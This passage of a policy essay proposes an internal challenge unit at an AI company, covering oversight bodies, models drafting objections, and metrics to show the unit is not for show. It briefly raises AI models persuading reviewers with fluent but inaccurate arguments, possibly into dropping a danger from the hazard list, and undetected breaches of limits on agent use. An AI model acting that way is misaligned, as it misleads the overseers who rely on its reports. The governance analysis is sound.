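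Israeli ministers have also backed a bill for a stronger version. According to The Times of Israel's *Ministers back bills creating new intelligence oversight body, banning ‘enemy’ flags*, the head of a largely independent unit would have to give a view on every matter before the security cabinet could decide it. The unit could not employ anyone who had served in an intelligence agency in the previous two years. An AI law could similarly forbid a release until a government unit had commented on the company's list. A minister or an executive could still skim the comment and go ahead. If the unit had to comment on everything, its comments would become routine, and a two-year ban on insiders would keep out many of the people who know where to look for problems.

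The persuasion study suggests that a government body would be better used to produce evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, supported the study, and several of the researchers work there. The institute could pay for almost 19,000 conversations, which a company's three-person unit could not, but it had no power to make a company answer. An internal unit that can demand an answer and a public institute that can produce the evidence would make up for each other's main weakness.

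### Letting the company's models object

A company could ask its own AI models to write the challenges. Before each release, they could draft an objection to every entry on the list and to every omission anyone could think of. They could also search test logs too long for three people to finish reading. Some gaps may be easier for a model to see than for a person. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for an AI system and lists among its defeaters that an AI may use strategies with no human equivalent, so comparing it with people understates the risk.

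Copies of one model share blind spots because they learned from the same data and training. To use invented figures, if each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular gap, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent reviewers will notice it. With ten copies of one model, the chance may be little more than 30 per cent. Staff could easily mistake the copies' agreement for ten independent opinions. Copies of a model have more in common than even the like-minded rival analysts Shryock warned about in 1974. Using a competitor's model would help somewhat, although companies train on much of the same public text.

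Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a second reason for caution. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A model that writes 20 fluent pages against the hazard list could persuade a tired committee without being right, and could just as easily persuade it to leave a danger off the list. The charter should therefore limit a challenge to two pages and require a member of the unit to check every factual claim in it and sign it. Models would then supply candidate objections and search results, and people would decide which objections are worth an executive's time.

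### If the unit is only for show

The most serious objection is that the unit could make the company look open without changing its decisions. An AI company has more to gain from this than AMAN did. AMAN's department worked in secret, but a company can mention its contrarians to journalists, regulators and job applicants, and may persuade them that outside checks are unnecessary. It could also hire its most effective critics and bind them to confidentiality. The public would then be worse off than if the unit had never existed, because the critics would no longer speak in public and the company's executives would be no more likely to listen to them.

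Nobody would need to act in bad faith for this to happen. Schuett's warning about auditors applies here, since a head who wants another term learns which subjects annoy his colleagues. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a survey in which some experts feared that safety cases without thorough outside evaluation could become a "box-checking exercise". Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known flaws in its systems before its 2017 data breach.

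A company could answer the objection only with a record that outsiders can check. Four counts, published together, would show most of what matters.

| Measure | Sign of a real unit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers proposed | Several a year, some of them inconvenient to a product | Members can propose trivial or far-fetched dangers to raise the count |
| Answered in writing, on time | Nearly all, with reasons that address the argument | Staff can send polite replies that avoid the point |
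| Adopted | Some lead to a new entry, test or threshold | The company may adopt only those that require no work |
| Later borne out | Adopted dangers do so more often than rejected ones | Severe harms are rare, so the count stays near zero for years |

For the last measure, the unit should count smaller events that point the same way: a minor incident, a model that unexpectedly passes a test, or another company or a regulator adding the same danger to its list. A proposal in April 2025 to keep persuasion on OpenAI's list would have gained support within six months, because Google added harmful manipulation to its own.

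A low adoption rate does not prove that the unit is for show, because the company's list may be good. If 15 per cent of proposals deserve adoption, a company that judges every one fairly has about a 14 per cent chance of adopting none of the first 12 and a 2 per cent chance of adopting none of the first 24. At eight proposals a year, readers would need about three years of records to become suspicious from the adoption rate alone, but they could judge the written answers much sooner.

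The public log could follow a table from the worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The table lists each defeater, or possible objection, with the part of the argument it attacks, and marks some as still open. One open entry is the risk that safety and cybersecurity teams break limits on their use of AI agents without being detected. The paper rates it moderate and suggests monitoring as a possible remedy. It also warns readers not to treat an open entry as evidence that the case will fail. Executives may find it easier to publish unresolved objections with that warning attached.

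The charter could also include an end date. After three years, the board's committee would publish the four counts, and the unit would close unless the committee voted to renew it. Executives who wanted to keep the unit because it impressed visitors would then have to point to something it had changed.
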